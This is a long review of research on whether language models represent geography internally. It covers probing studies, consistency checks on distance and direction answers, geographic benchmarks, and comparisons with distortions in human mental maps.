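The shuffled coordinates identified each city just as clearly as the true ones, so the gain must come from having the cities in the right arrangement. A probe cannot provide evidence this strong that an accurate map is useful to a model. But the models read the supplied coordinates instead of building their own map, and removing the coordinates at test time reduced accuracy to chance or below. The 0.90 is therefore best read as what a model can do when given a good map, not as evidence that ordinary training produces one.

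In this setting at least, how accurately a probe can decode coordinates from a model is a very weak predictor of how well the model will use them in a new task. Yang and Park measured how well a linear probe recovered coordinates within each group across the 278 models, and how well a probe fitted on one group worked on the other. Both scores had correlations between -0.16 and 0.16 with accuracy on the mixed questions. A probe for the *answer* to the angle question did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.32.

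Yang and Park also transferred the ability between models. They trained two poor models to imitate the layer 5 activations of a good one, and continued this during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from below 0.10 to about 0.28 in one model and 0.27 in the other. Training the poor models to imitate the good model's outputs didn't help, so the activations evidently contain something useful that the outputs don't transmit. But imitation copies everything in layer 5, so this experiment can't show that the useful part is the map. The shuffled coordinates are a better control for that.

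In another experiment, the training text never related the two groups of cities, and the models learned two separate maps. Further training on lines that connected the groups didn't join the maps, and none of the 25 runs generalised to mixed questions. Training a model to imitate the activations of one that had seen both groups together raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.32. So a model may have an accurate map of each of two regions and still be unable to relate a place in one to a place in the other, and separate R² scores for the regions would not reveal this.

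### Distances and bearings in sentences

Park's lines look more like a programming language than English. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) used sentences instead. They placed 1,024 invented places on a 100 by 100 km grid and wrote statements giving the distance and bearing from one place to another. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model already trained on ordinary text, on these statements. Each place name was a new token, so the model could not learn anything from its spelling.

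Two such statements can determine a third. If the library is 3 km east of the station and the school is 4 km north of the station, the school is 5 km from the library, 37 degrees west of north. Xia and colleagues trained the model on 80% of all pairs and tested it on the rest, keeping both directions of a pair in the same set so that the model couldn't just reverse a statement it had seen. The average error was 0.11% for distance and 0.79% for bearing. With only 40% of the pairs in training, the errors were 2.63% and 5.36%.

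The pairs covered the whole grid, although the study's title calls the descriptions local. Even in the 40% version, the model learned how each place related to about 400 others. In principle, one distance and bearing from a known place is enough to locate a new one. The results therefore show that the model can combine statements into a consistent layout, but not that it can do so from a few scattered statements about neighbours.

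Xia and colleagues then probed the last-layer activation for each place name. A small neural network recovered the coordinates of held-out places with an average error of 1.2 km, compared with 39 km before the language model was trained on the statements. Even without a probe, distances between activations had a correlation of 0.90 with distances on the grid. A linear probe recovered the coordinates less accurately than the neural network. The gap between the two probes was wider for models trained on routes through the grid, where the linear probe's average error reached 18.7 km. The neural network's average error on these models ranged from 3 to 11 km, depending on the model and on whether the probe was locating a named place or the current point on a route.

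The two probes differed most when they received the activations for two places and had to predict the distance between them. The neural network's R² was close to 1, while the linear probe's was 0.20. Distance is not a weighted sum of coordinates, so a linear probe would fail even if it received the exact coordinates of both places. Its low score is therefore not evidence against the map. Comparing the probes is informative when they predict the positions themselves, because a linear formula could in principle succeed at that task.

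When Xia and colleagues trained the model only to answer questions, and not to predict the questions' own words, its distance errors fell to 0.003%. But the neural network that decoded the map now misplaced places by 23 km on average, and distances between activations had almost no relation to distances on the grid. The researchers conclude that accurate prediction doesn't require a well-structured arrangement of the individual places.

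That conclusion may be too strong, because they probed the last layer. In this type of model, the computation at later tokens can use what earlier layers computed for a place name, but not the output of the last layer. When the training loss excludes the model's prediction after the name, training doesn't directly shape the last layer's activation there. The map could still exist a few layers earlier, and probing every layer would show whether it does.

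Other tests suggest that the model can reuse what it learned from the statements. After extra training on questions about whether a place lies inside a circle or triangle, it answered correctly at least 97% of the time for places that had never appeared in such questions. Xia and colleagues also trained the model on shortest routes through the grid, leaving out 200 places. For routes between those places, a model that had first learned the distances and bearings began its route about 5 km from the right starting point, compared with 49 km for one that hadn't, but neither model produced any exact shortest routes.

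When the training routes included the 200 places but no routes between them, the model found the exact shortest route between two of them 84% of the time. But when the researchers forced a detour by replacing one road in a correct route with another, the model's next choice of road was possible in only 12% of cases. It recovered better at junctions where the training routes often turned, so its knowledge of the roads seems patchy. Studies of models trained on taxi routes also show that a model can predict accurately whether the street map it has learned is faithful or faulty.

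### Identifying a hidden city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on the real distances between named cities and a city identified only by an invented code. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances in the prompt or writing out any reasoning.

Suppose the hidden city is about 1,050 km from Madrid, 880 km from Berlin and 1,100 km from Rome. The first two distances leave two possible positions, and the third leaves only Paris. The model could have worked this out on a map, but it may already have memorised how far Paris is from many cities. In that case, treating the code as another name for Paris would have made the training sentences easier to predict. Yang and Park cite a 2025 study by Wang, Engels and colleagues, which found that much of this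 kind of generalisation amounts to adding a vector that points towards a concept the model already has.

This may explain why distances were enough to identify Paris but not to add Atlantis to a model's map. The model that identified Paris had already learned about the city, while Atlantis needed a new position that all seven tasks could use. The models also differed greatly in size and training, so the comparison is only suggestive. A more direct test of whether a large model can work from a map would be to give it distances from a point in the open ocean and then ask for directions to that point.

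### From invented text to ordinary text

These experiments answer one general objection to the idea of a map inside a language model. They show that predicting the next token can produce an accurate layout even when the names are meaningless and nearby places don't appear together more often than distant ones. A model trained this way can learn from the content of statements without having to rely on which words appear together. The experiments don't show how Llama-2 acquired its geographic information, because ordinary text offers both sources and co-occurrence alone can produce something like a map.

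Ordinary text also provides much less evidence of most towns' exact positions than Park's distance data does. In that data, each city appears about 400 times in the million lines, always with an exact number, and the model trains on those lines 42 times. A writer is more likely to mention that a town is in Bavaria than to give its bearing from Lyon, and a model can predict most of the text that follows from the region alone. The invented tasks reward precise positions in every line, so a precise map in Park's models is weak evidence for one in a model trained on Wikipedia and web pages.

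The agreement between models trained on several tasks might carry over better to models trained on ordinary text. Such text includes weather reports, travel directions, histories and timetables. If these act like separate tasks, they could push a model towards a representation that serves them all, but nobody has shown that they do. In Park's experiments every task was an exact function of the same coordinates, whereas a history of Alsace and a railway timetable draw on different facts about Strasbourg.

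Yang and Park also tested one result on language models trained on ordinary text, using Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. They taught the models that invented people lived in invented cities, and that the cities were in invented countries, then asked which country a person lived in, a task that involves no coordinates. Imitating a better model's activations raised the smaller model's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, while keeping its activations close to their own earlier values raised it only to 0.26. The gain came from a layer near the end of the model, and an early layer added nothing. The method of transferring activations therefore works beyond the artificial world, but the experiment did not test whether Pythia's own map of the Earth helps it answer questions.

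The difficulty of adding places may matter most for deployed models. A company that wants its model to know about a new town might train it on sentences giving the town's distance from its neighbours, then check the result with more questions about distance. Park's results suggest that the model could pass this check and still be unable to say which direction the town lies in. Xia and colleagues taught a thousand new places to a model trained on ordinary text, but the places were on a grid with no connection to the Earth, and the training damaged the model's general language ability. These studies did not test whether a large model can fit an invented town into the geography it has already learned and then answer every kind of question about it.

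## Asking models about distance, direction and position

Researchers can study a model's geographic knowledge by asking it questions, even when its developer keeps the weights private. They can infer little from a single correct answer about how the model produced it. But true distances and directions constrain one another, so researchers can check whether a large set of answers all fit the same layout.

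### What consistent answers have to satisfy

A model's answers are metrically consistent if they could all be true of one set of positions. The simplest checks are that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and that the direct distance between two places is no longer than a detour through a third. The second check is the triangle inequality:

$$d(A,C) \le d(A,B) + d(B,C)$$

Suppose a model puts A 300 km from B, B 400 km from C, and A 900 km from C. Going from A to C through B covers only 700 km, so the three answers can't all be true. If the first two are right, A and C are between 100 and 700 km apart.

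The check doesn't show which answer is wrong, and it doesn't measure accuracy. If the true distances are 300, 400 and 500 km, this model got two of them exactly right and its average error is 27%, but a model that doubled every distance would pass.

The triangle inequality is also easy to satisfy. Any three distances between 500 and 1,000 km satisfy it, and so does a model that answers "500 km" to every question. Testing for it is informative only when some distances are much shorter than others.

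The natural way to check a model's answers about direction is to swap the two places. On a flat map, this changes the direction by exactly 180 degrees, but on a globe that is only roughly true, and only over short distances. The shortest route from London to Tokyo starts at a bearing of 32 degrees, a little east of north, and the shortest route back starts at 336 degrees, a little west of north. A test that required opposite directions would count these two correct answers as a contradiction.

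Answers can pass every check on pairs and triples and still not fit on the Earth. If four cities are each 1,000 km from the other three, all the triangles are fine, but there is no way to place the cities on a flat map or on a globe of the Earth's size. A complete test uses the fact that each city corresponds to an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the Earth, $p_i$, and that

$$p_i \cdot p_j = \cos(d_{ij}/r)$$

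where *r* is the Earth's radius. Because each arrow has three coordinates, the table of these cosines can have at most three positive eigenvalues and no negative ones. The table for the four cities has four positive eigenvalues, so it fails.

### A map rebuilt from a model's answers

In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023) first asked early open models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters for the coordinates of 3,527 cities. The larger LLaMA model, a predecessor of Llama-2, had an average error of 386 km with one wording of the question. They describe this as 85% lower than Word2Vec's error in the 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues.

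However, LLaMA gave usable coordinates for only 31% of the cities in that test, probably the ones it knew best. When the prompt included three worked examples, it gave coordinates for 99% of the cities, but the average error rose to between 1,069 and 1,634 km, depending on the prompt's wording. That is still 37% to 59% lower than Word2Vec's 2,612 km.

Bhandari and colleagues then asked the same model for the distance between every pair of 93 US cities. They used multidimensional scaling to turn the answers into a map, aligned it with the real map using 92 of the cities, and measured how far the remaining city was from its true position. They repeated this for every city and also tried distances from other sources.

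| Source of the distances | Average error |
|---|---|
| True distances | 190 km |
| Distances given by the model | 347 km |
| How often the model completed "X is near" with the other city | 751 km |
| Co-occurrence counts in web text | 1,237 km |
| Random distances | 1,440 km |

Even the true distances produced an error of 190 km, probably because the alignment treated a degree of longitude as equal to a degree of latitude. In the middle of the United States, a degree of longitude is more than a fifth shorter. The model's distances therefore account for only part of the 347 km error.

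The co-occurrence baseline is weaker than it needed to be. Bhandari and colleagues converted raw counts into distances without correcting for how often each city appears, and earlier studies got much better maps from word counts after making this correction. The prompts also named each city's state, so a model that knew only roughly how far apart the states are could have given fairly good distances. A baseline using the distances between state centres would have been a useful comparison.

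The model's distances had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones, but neither this correlation nor the map measures whether the answers were consistent with each other. Multidimensional scaling produces a map even from conflicting answers, by finding a compromise between them. The differences between the distances on the map and those the model gave would show how consistent the answers were, but the study reports only the errors in position.

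In another test, Bhandari and colleagues had LLaMA complete phrases such as "Albany is near" and "Albany and". LLaMA named closer cities after "near" than after "and", which the researchers took as evidence of genuine geographic awareness. They controlled for how often two cities appear in the same sentence. It would be better to control for how often the exact phrase "X is near Y" appears, because a model could learn which names follow "near" without representing any distances. The researchers cite a 2016 study by Derungs and Purves that had already drawn maps of nearness from a simple table of word sequences.

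### Small towns and road distances

In *Exploring challenges of Large Language Models in estimating the distance*, Karimi and Janowicz (2024) asked ChatGPT for distances in Austria, Iran, France and the United States. They concluded that it did well on major cities and poorly on small towns, and that the language of the question affected the answers.

| Cities | Google Maps route | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
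| Vienna – Salzburg | 295 km | 295 km |
| Zwettl – Bad Goisern | 211 km | 220 km |
| Vienna – Feldkirch (Austria) | 633 km | 560 km |
| Tehran – Isfahan | 440 km | 445 km in English, 455 km in Persian |
| Kashmar – Kesheh | 895 km | 110 km in English, 57 km in Persian |

There is little evidence for this conclusion. ChatGPT's distance between the small towns of Zwettl and Bad Goisern was only 4% off, which is better than its answer for Vienna and the Austrian Feldkirch. The evidence that it fails on small towns therefore comes only from Kashmar and Kesheh. Naming their provinces raised the English answer to 465 km, still only about half the true distance. The language of the question made little difference for Tehran and Isfahan, and the answers for Kashmar and Kesheh were badly wrong in both languages.

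ChatGPT had less trouble with names shared by several places than the text of the study suggests. It gave separate distances from New York to Springfield, Massachusetts (227 km, compared with 230 km by road) and Springfield, Virginia (365 km, compared with 398 km by road).

ChatGPT's answer of 295 km for Vienna to Salzburg matches the road distance almost exactly, which suggests that it had memorised a figure from travel writing or a distance table. The two cities are about 250 km apart in a straight line, so a model that measured the distance on an internal map would not arrive at 295. ChatGPT's answers for Tehran to Isfahan are also close to the road distance, and about 100 km more than the straight-line distance.

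Road distances can make a model look inconsistent even when each of its answers is reasonable. If A, B and C lie around a lake, and a model gives straight-line distances for A–B and B–C but the road distance for A–C, the third distance could be longer than the other two combined. Road distances also distort a map rebuilt from the model's answers, because multidimensional scaling can only find the straight-line distances that best approximate them, as *Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces* (2019) points out. Prompts that test consistency should therefore specify straight-line distances.

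### Land or water

A test that circulated online in 2025 draws a world map from a model's answers about coordinates. It divides the globe into a grid, typically with a point every 2 degrees, or about 16,000 points. For each point, the tester gives the model the latitude and longitude in a separate request and asks it to answer "Land" or "Water". The tester then rescales the model's probabilities for the two words to add up to 1 and shades the point accordingly. If the model's developer doesn't reveal the probabilities, the tester can ask several times and count the answers.

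The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, labelled the whole world as land. The 7-billion-parameter version produced smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be. Much larger models, such as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, produced recognisable coastlines. Training also mattered, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on programming did noticeably worse than the original.

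The blobs are evidence that the small models did more than memorise the coordinates of towns. They seem to have generalised to the points in between. If 15°N 12°E and 15°N 14°E are both on land, 15°N 13°E probably is too. A model that had stored only those coordinates would probably show spots of land around heavily populated areas and uncertainty elsewhere.

But this requires only a rule that links pairs of numbers to the word "land", which a model could learn from the many coordinates in its training text. One of the Qwen maps had a faint cross through the points where latitude and longitude are the same number. Nothing on the Earth's surface matches this cross, so that model was evidently responding partly to the digits themselves.

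The test can also underestimate what a model has learned about geography. A person who can sketch the continents from memory might struggle to say whether 34°S 58°W is on land, and a model might have learned that Uruguay is north of the River Plate without connecting either to those coordinates. Researchers could test for such knowledge by asking about positions relative to named places, such as whether a point 500 km south of Paris is on land. If the model misplaced the same coastline in both tests, that would suggest that it uses the same stored information for both.

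### Directions when everything is in the question

Some tests of direction name no real places, so memorized geography can't help. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) tested 28 models on 5,760 questions about people travelling along lakes, islands, parks and roads. For example, the water is to the west of someone on the east shore of a lake, but to the east of someone on the east shore of an island. Each question had eight possible answers, so guessing would score 0.125.

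OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 0.92, compared with 0.60 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best model in the original 2024 study. Models trained to reason before answering generally did best, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did much better than the chat model it was built from.

Even so, accuracy varied with details that shouldn't matter, such as whether the traveller was walking or on a unicycle. Errors were also asymmetric. For instance, a model might often answer "north" when the correct answer was "north-east", but rarely the reverse. Cohn and Blackwell would not expect this asymmetry from purely logical reasoning. Accuracy also fell slightly when the traveller turned back.

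The road questions were by far the hardest, and o1 scored only 0.55 on them. GPT-4.5 got every road question wrong and every other question right, which made Cohn and Blackwell wonder whether it had been trained on their benchmark. They also conceded that the road questions could be better worded.

### "Near", "far" and pairs of opposite questions

*Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) is the closest thing to a published consistency test of recent models. It tests eight open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about 506 local electoral districts in England. The questions come in opposing pairs, such as "Is X east of Y?" and "Is X west of Y?", or "Is X close to Y?" and "Is X far from Y?" The table shows how often each model got both questions in a pair right, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

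| Model | Yes/no, without | Yes/no, with | Multiple choice, without | Multiple choice, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 40% | 49% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 41% | 24% | 16% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3% | 31% | 29% | 19% |

Random guessing on the yes/no questions would get both questions in a pair right 25% of the time. A model that always answered "yes" would get half of the individual questions right but never a whole pair. Qwen3-1.7B came close to this without step-by-step reasoning, answering 49% of the individual questions correctly.

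Radouane and colleagues describe step-by-step reasoning as largely ineffective. That fits the multiple-choice results, where the share of pairs answered correctly fell in all eight models, but not the yes/no results, where it rose in all eight. Their measure combines consistency with accuracy, so a model that wrongly answers that X is west of Y, and then that X is not east of Y, gets no credit for being consistent.

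One can separate the two on the yes/no questions. When a model gets only one question in a pair right, it has given the same answer to both. If the reported accuracy covers both questions in each pair, the share of such pairs is twice the difference between the accuracy and the share of pairs with both answers correct. For Qwen3-8B, this share fell from 74% without step-by-step reasoning to 43% with it. Most of these repeated answers are contradictions, though answering "no" to both east and west makes sense if the model takes X to be due north.

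In the same study, Radouane and colleagues estimated the distance at which each model switches from "close" to "far". They compared the distances of pairs the model called close with those of pairs it called far, and took the threshold to be where the two distributions cross. For the English districts, Llama-3.1-8B's threshold was about 17 km with yes/no questions and 43 km with multiple choice. For places in the United States, it was about 1,800 km with yes/no questions and 1,400 km with multiple choice.

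These shifts can occur even if the model's map is consistent, since people also use "near" differently for a corner shop and an airport. The multiple-choice format may also create its own threshold. The researchers counted districts within about 48 km as close and offered one correct option and two incorrect ones, so a model could pick the nearest of the three without a fixed idea of "close". Asking for distances in kilometres would avoid the problem.

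Radouane and colleagues also added measurements to the questions and explicitly defined how far counts as "far", but the models did no better. The lack of an internal map can't explain a model's wrong answer when the model already has the relevant measurement.

Their paired questions reverse the relation but keep X and Y in the same order, so they don't test whether "X is east of Y" agrees with "Y is west of X". No published study appears to have tested current models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on this agreement, on whether they give the same distance in both directions, or on whether their distances satisfy the triangle inequality.

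### Separating recall from calculation

A model may give a wrong distance because it hasn't learned where the places are or because it calculates badly. *UrbanGeoEval* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes with two sets of questions. The first has about 54,000 multiple-choice questions on facts about 18 cities, which models must answer from memory. The second has 3,148 problems that supply all the information needed, including coordinates.

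From memory, GPT-4o correctly answered only 39% of questions about the addresses, coordinates and distances of individual places. It correctly answered 76% of questions about a place's type, which the name often reveals.

The next table shows how well models calculated distances and directions when the prompt included the coordinates. The scores apparently run from 0 to 10 and give partial credit for answers that are nearly right.

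| Model | Distance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.55 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.45 | 3.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.76 | 6.53 |
| o3-mini | 9.94 | 8.54 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9.99 | 9.74 |

The distance and direction between two places are calculated from the same four coordinates, so GPT-4o's low score on direction can't be due to missing knowledge. Models trained to reason outperformed the others by much more on direction than on distance. Bao and colleagues found that smaller models often followed a valid method but made arithmetic errors. Models also had trouble working out shapes from their coordinates, and some invented connections between roads.

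*GPSBench* also suggests that recall and calculation are separate abilities. Given the coordinates of two points, GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on both distance and bearing. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 14 models at naming the city at a given position, scored only 23% on that task, although it named the right country 97% of the time. Training a Qwen3 model further on the benchmark improved its calculations overall but slightly reduced its scores on tasks that require geographic knowledge.

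In the benchmark's noise test, the researchers shifted the coordinates, typically by up to about a kilometre, and accuracy barely changed. They concluded that the models weren't relying on memorised strings of digits. This is weak evidence, because such a shift leaves the digits before the second decimal place mostly unchanged. The models also named the right city in only 6% to 9% of cases at any level of noise, so accuracy had little room to fall.

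In a more convincing check, models had to supply a city's longitude from its name and latitude. On average, they came within 0.1 degrees only 8% of the time, so they evidently hadn't memorised a full database of coordinates. However, the questions included obscure towns, such as a San Diego at 10 degrees north, far from California, so the result is weak evidence about whether models have memorised the coordinates of famous cities.

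Adding coordinates to questions from two other benchmarks raised accuracy, though the samples were small. It rose from 76% to 82% on 66 questions about maps, and by 23 percentage points on 22 questions about directions between cities. Some of the direction questions tend to produce errors that people also make. The models may not have learned the coordinates, or may have learned them but not used them.

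### Where an answer comes from

A model that correctly says how far Salzburg is from Isfahan may have memorised the distance, recalled both cities' coordinates and calculated it, or used positions represented in its activations without ever producing coordinates as numbers. The table shows what to expect in each case.

| Test | Memorised distances | Coordinates plus arithmetic | Positions in the activations |
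|---|---|---|---|
| Two famous cities that texts rarely mention together | Poor answers | Good answers | Good answers |
| A town the model has in the wrong place | Unrelated errors in its distances | Errors that match the coordinates the model states | Errors that fit one wrong position |
| No written reasoning before the answer | Little change | Probably much worse | Little change |

The first test needs pairs of famous cities, because otherwise the cause of a failure is unclear. Kashmar and Kesheh are both obscure towns and are rarely mentioned together, so ChatGPT's wrong answer could mean that it had not learned the distance or that it had not learned where the towns were. Xia and colleagues could rule out memorised distances in their artificial world because they knew which pairs the training text contained. For a commercial model, outsiders can only estimate which pairs the training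 text contained, based on how often each pair appears online.

The second test uses the model's mistakes. If a model wrongly places a town 100 km too far east, the distances it gives from the town to places further east should be too short, and those to places further west too long. A researcher can find the single position that best fits all the answers about the town, then check how much error remains. There is no reason to expect memorised distances to fit a single wrong position. Comparing that position with the coordinates the model gives for the town would help show whether both come from the same information.

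Step-by-step reasoning complicates the third test. A model that writes down one set of coordinates and applies the distance formula correctly will pass every consistency check, even if the coordinates are wrong. Passing is therefore weak evidence of a map in the activations when the model is allowed to reason step by step. It is stronger evidence when the model answers directly, though still not conclusive, because a large model may be able to do some of the arithmetic internally. Some current models reason by default, so researchers have to confirm that reasoning is turned off.

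A model may also use different sources for different questions. It could repeat a memorised road distance for Vienna and Salzburg, but calculate the distance for a less common pair. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found spatial information in models' activations, and changing those activations shifted the answers, but relational, orientation and coordinate tasks relied on largely separate features. If geographic knowledge is divided in the same way, a model's distances and directions could each be consistent but contradict each other. A consistency test should therefore ask for both and check whether one layout can fit all the answers.

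## Model errors compared with the distortions in human mental maps

People also give inconsistent answers about distance. In a 1980 experiment that Tversky (1992) describes in *Distortions in Cognitive Maps*, students at Arizona State University judged ordinary campus buildings to be closer to a landmark than the landmark was to those buildings. These answers violate symmetry, the basic requirement that the distance between two points be the same in both directions.

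Psychologists use "cognitive map" to mean whatever people draw on to answer questions about where places are, and they treat errors in the answers as clues to how the map works. If language models make the same errors, they may store information about places in a similar way, or they may have learned the errors from people's writing.

### Judging cities by their states

Reno, Nevada, is farther west than San Diego, California, although San Diego is on the Pacific coast and Reno is well inland. Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations*, asked people to show the direction from one American city to another by drawing a line on a circle with north at the top. Most drew Reno east of San Diego.

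Stevens and Coupe proposed that people remember how states lie relative to each other and which state each city is in, and store the relation between two places directly only if both are in the same larger unit. People wrongly infer that San Diego is west of Reno because California is mostly west of Nevada. Most people also wrongly think that Portland, Maine, is farther north than Portland, Oregon, apparently because Maine borders Canada and Oregon doesn't.

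Stevens and Coupe found the same errors when people learned invented maps. The learners can't have picked up the errors from other people's descriptions, because nobody had described the maps.

Response times support the same conclusion. In a 1981 study of cities in North Dakota and Minnesota, people took longer to judge which of two cities was farther east when the cities were close together, but only if both were in the same state. If they were in different states, people answered quickly no matter how far apart the cities were, as though knowing the states was enough.

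### Straightened continents

*Distortions in Memory for Maps* (Tversky, 1981) used the same drawing task with Stanford students and proposed two further sources of error. One is alignment, in which people remember neighbouring shapes as more lined up than they are. North America and Europe look like a pair on a world map, so people mentally move Europe south until the two are level. Rome is north of Philadelphia, but 78% of the students drew it to the south. People also move South America west until it is directly below North America. Lima is east of Miami, but 86% put it to the west.

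In rotation, people mentally turn a tilted shape upright. San Francisco Bay runs from northwest to southeast, but people tend to think of it as running north to south. As a result, 72% of the students put Berkeley east of Palo Alto, although it is actually to the west. *Rotation, orientation and cognitive mapping* (1994) found a similar rotation of 15 degrees in judgments about Israeli cities.

Tversky attributed both errors to general habits of perception. Students made them with meaningless shapes too, and warning them in advance didn't help.

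### An imagined viewpoint

Tversky describes an experiment in which Holyoak and Mah (1982) asked people in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to judge the distances between seven cities from San Francisco to New York. Some had to imagine themselves on the East Coast and others on the West Coast. Both groups exaggerated the distances near their imagined position relative to those farther away. For example, a person imagining themselves on the East Coast would tend to exaggerate the distance between New York and Pittsburgh relative to the distance between San Francisco and Salt Lake City.

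This happens because people make finer distinctions among places near their reference point. All the participants were actually in Michigan, so the distortion must depend partly on how people approach the question, rather than being a fixed feature of a stored map.

### Guessing latitudes

Friedman and Brown (2000), in *Reasoning About Geography*, doubted that people consult a distorted mental map. They asked 60 students at the University of Alberta to estimate the latitudes of 68 cities in North America, Europe and North Africa. If the students' mental maps had placed all of Europe too far south, they should have underestimated the latitudes of all European cities by a similar amount.

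The students' estimates fell into groups with sharp gaps between them. They placed Mediterranean cities such as Rome, Madrid and Athens much too far south, but had a more realistic idea of northern and central Europe. They grouped the Mediterranean cities of Nice and Marseille with Paris, presumably because they thought of France as a northern country. In North America, there were gaps at both US borders and between the northern and southern United States.

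Friedman and Brown think people reason from what they know about a region, much of which isn't spatial. Someone who knows that Greece is warm, and that warm countries tend to be near the equator, might guess that Athens is at 15 degrees north, when it is at 38.

They also repeated the drawing task and found the alignment error only when they paired a city in the northern United States with a Mediterranean one. Seattle and Paris, one of Tversky's original pairs, don't fit this account. Both belong to the northern groups, but 54% of the Stanford students put Paris south of Seattle, although it is slightly north.

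### Fourteen questions for three models

Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, based a test of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 on these findings. They asked each model for the intercardinal direction (northeast, southeast, southwest or northwest) from one city to another and told it to give only the direction. They expected the states, countries or continents containing the cities to suggest the wrong answer in seven of the 14 questions, but not in the other seven. They put each question to each model ten times, starting afresh each time. The last three columns show how many of the ten answers were correct.

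| Question | Misleading region? | Correct answer | Usual wrong answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington to Philadelphia | Yes | Northeast | Northwest | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| San Diego to Reno | Yes | Northwest | Northeast | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Memphis to Milwaukee | Yes | Northeast | Northwest | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tijuana to San Antonio | Yes | Southeast | Northeast | 3 | 1 | 0 |
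| Portland, Oregon, to Toronto | Yes | Southeast | Northeast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monaco to Chicago | Yes | Southwest | Northwest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome to Philadelphia | Yes | Southwest | Northwest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dallas to San Antonio | No | Southwest | – | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| San Antonio to Houston | No | Northeast | Southeast | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Minneapolis to Chicago | No | Southeast | – | 10 | 10 | 10 |
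| Santo Domingo to Miami | No | Northwest | – | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Havana to Philadelphia | No | Northeast | Northwest | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| New York to Quito | No | Southwest | Southeast | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lisbon to New York | No | Northwest | – | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On the misleading questions, GPT-3.5 scored 15.7%, GPT-4 32.9% and Llama-2 7.1%. On the other questions, both GPT models scored 85.7% and Llama-2 88.6%. Fulman and colleagues give overall scores of 47.3%, 55.3% and 44.7%, but they divided by 150 answers instead of 140. The correct figures are 50.7%, 59.3% and 47.9%.

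The gap is large, but it is based on seven questions of each kind. Asking each question ten times adds little, because the model was either always right or always wrong in 35 of the 42 sets of ten answers.

The misleading questions were also harder because the true direction was, on average, closer to due north, south, east or west, so a small error was enough to produce the wrong answer. Toronto is only 4 degrees south of due east from Portland on the flat map that Fulman and colleagues used. In six of the seven misleading questions, most wrong answers still had the nearest main direction right, such as east for Toronto. Fulman and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on associations in text, but a model with a slightly inaccurate map would produce the same pattern.

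Three of the answers counted as wrong are correct if direction means the starting direction of the shortest route on a globe. The shortest route from Portland to Toronto starts at a bearing of about 78 degrees, which is north of east, and the shortest routes from Monaco to Chicago and from Rome to Philadelphia both start towards the northwest. The models may have learned these headings from text about flights, or they may have made Tversky's alignment error, and the wording of the questions doesn't let us tell which. Without these three questions, GPT-3.5 answered 11 of the remaining 40 misleading questions correctly, GPT-4 answered 23 and Llama-2 answered 5. The gap is smaller for GPT-4, but it remains for all three models.

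Regional reasoning may also lead to the wrong answer on two of the supposedly safe questions. Most of the United States lies northwest of Cuba, and "northwest" was the usual wrong answer for Havana to Philadelphia, which GPT-3.5 never got right. Most of South America lies southeast of the United States, and GPT-4 usually answered "southeast" for New York to Quito, which it never got right. These two questions account for every error the GPT models made in the safe group. Moving them to the other group would strengthen the case for regional reasoning, but such patterns are easy to find after seeing the answers.

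Fulman and colleagues report that the models they tested, which date from 2023, could recall accurate coordinates when asked but didn't seem to use them for directions. Newer models such as GPT-5.1 calculate bearings almost perfectly when given coordinates, so a current model that wrote down both cities' coordinates first would probably avoid many of these errors. A repeat of the study should compare direct answers with answers given after written reasoning to find out whether the regional bias persists.

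### Where people and models draw vague boundaries

Some regions have no official boundary, so human opinion is the only standard for judging a model's answer. Long before language models, geographers asked people to outline areas such as downtown Santa Barbara. *Large Language Models for Understanding Spatial Experience?* (Lin, 2026) compared models' answers with people's for neighbourhoods in Chicago and for Central Ohio.

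Lin used 4,529 boundaries that Chicago residents had drawn for 127 neighbourhoods. Lin gave GPT-4o the neighbourhoods' names, and it returned addresses for the corners of each one. The overlap with the residents' boundaries was mostly above 50%. GPT-4o's neighbourhoods were less likely to cover areas with low population density or with more non-White and Hispanic residents.

A group of 232 people had said whether each of 67 Ohio cities was in Central Ohio. Lin asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older models the same question as many times as there were people. The models' combined answers matched the people's well, scoring above 0.8 on standard measures of agreement. However, the models gave nearly the same answer every time, while people disagreed even about Bexley, a suburb of Columbus that seems clearly to be in Central Ohio.

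Repeated answers from a single model should vary less than answers from people who have lived in different places. Lin told the models to answer as a newcomer or a long-term resident to create more variety, but this made no noticeable difference. In Holyoak and Mah's experiment, people's distance estimates changed when they imagined being on a different coast. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but Lin's result gives a reason to doubt that a model told to take a viewpoint will show the distortions that come with it.

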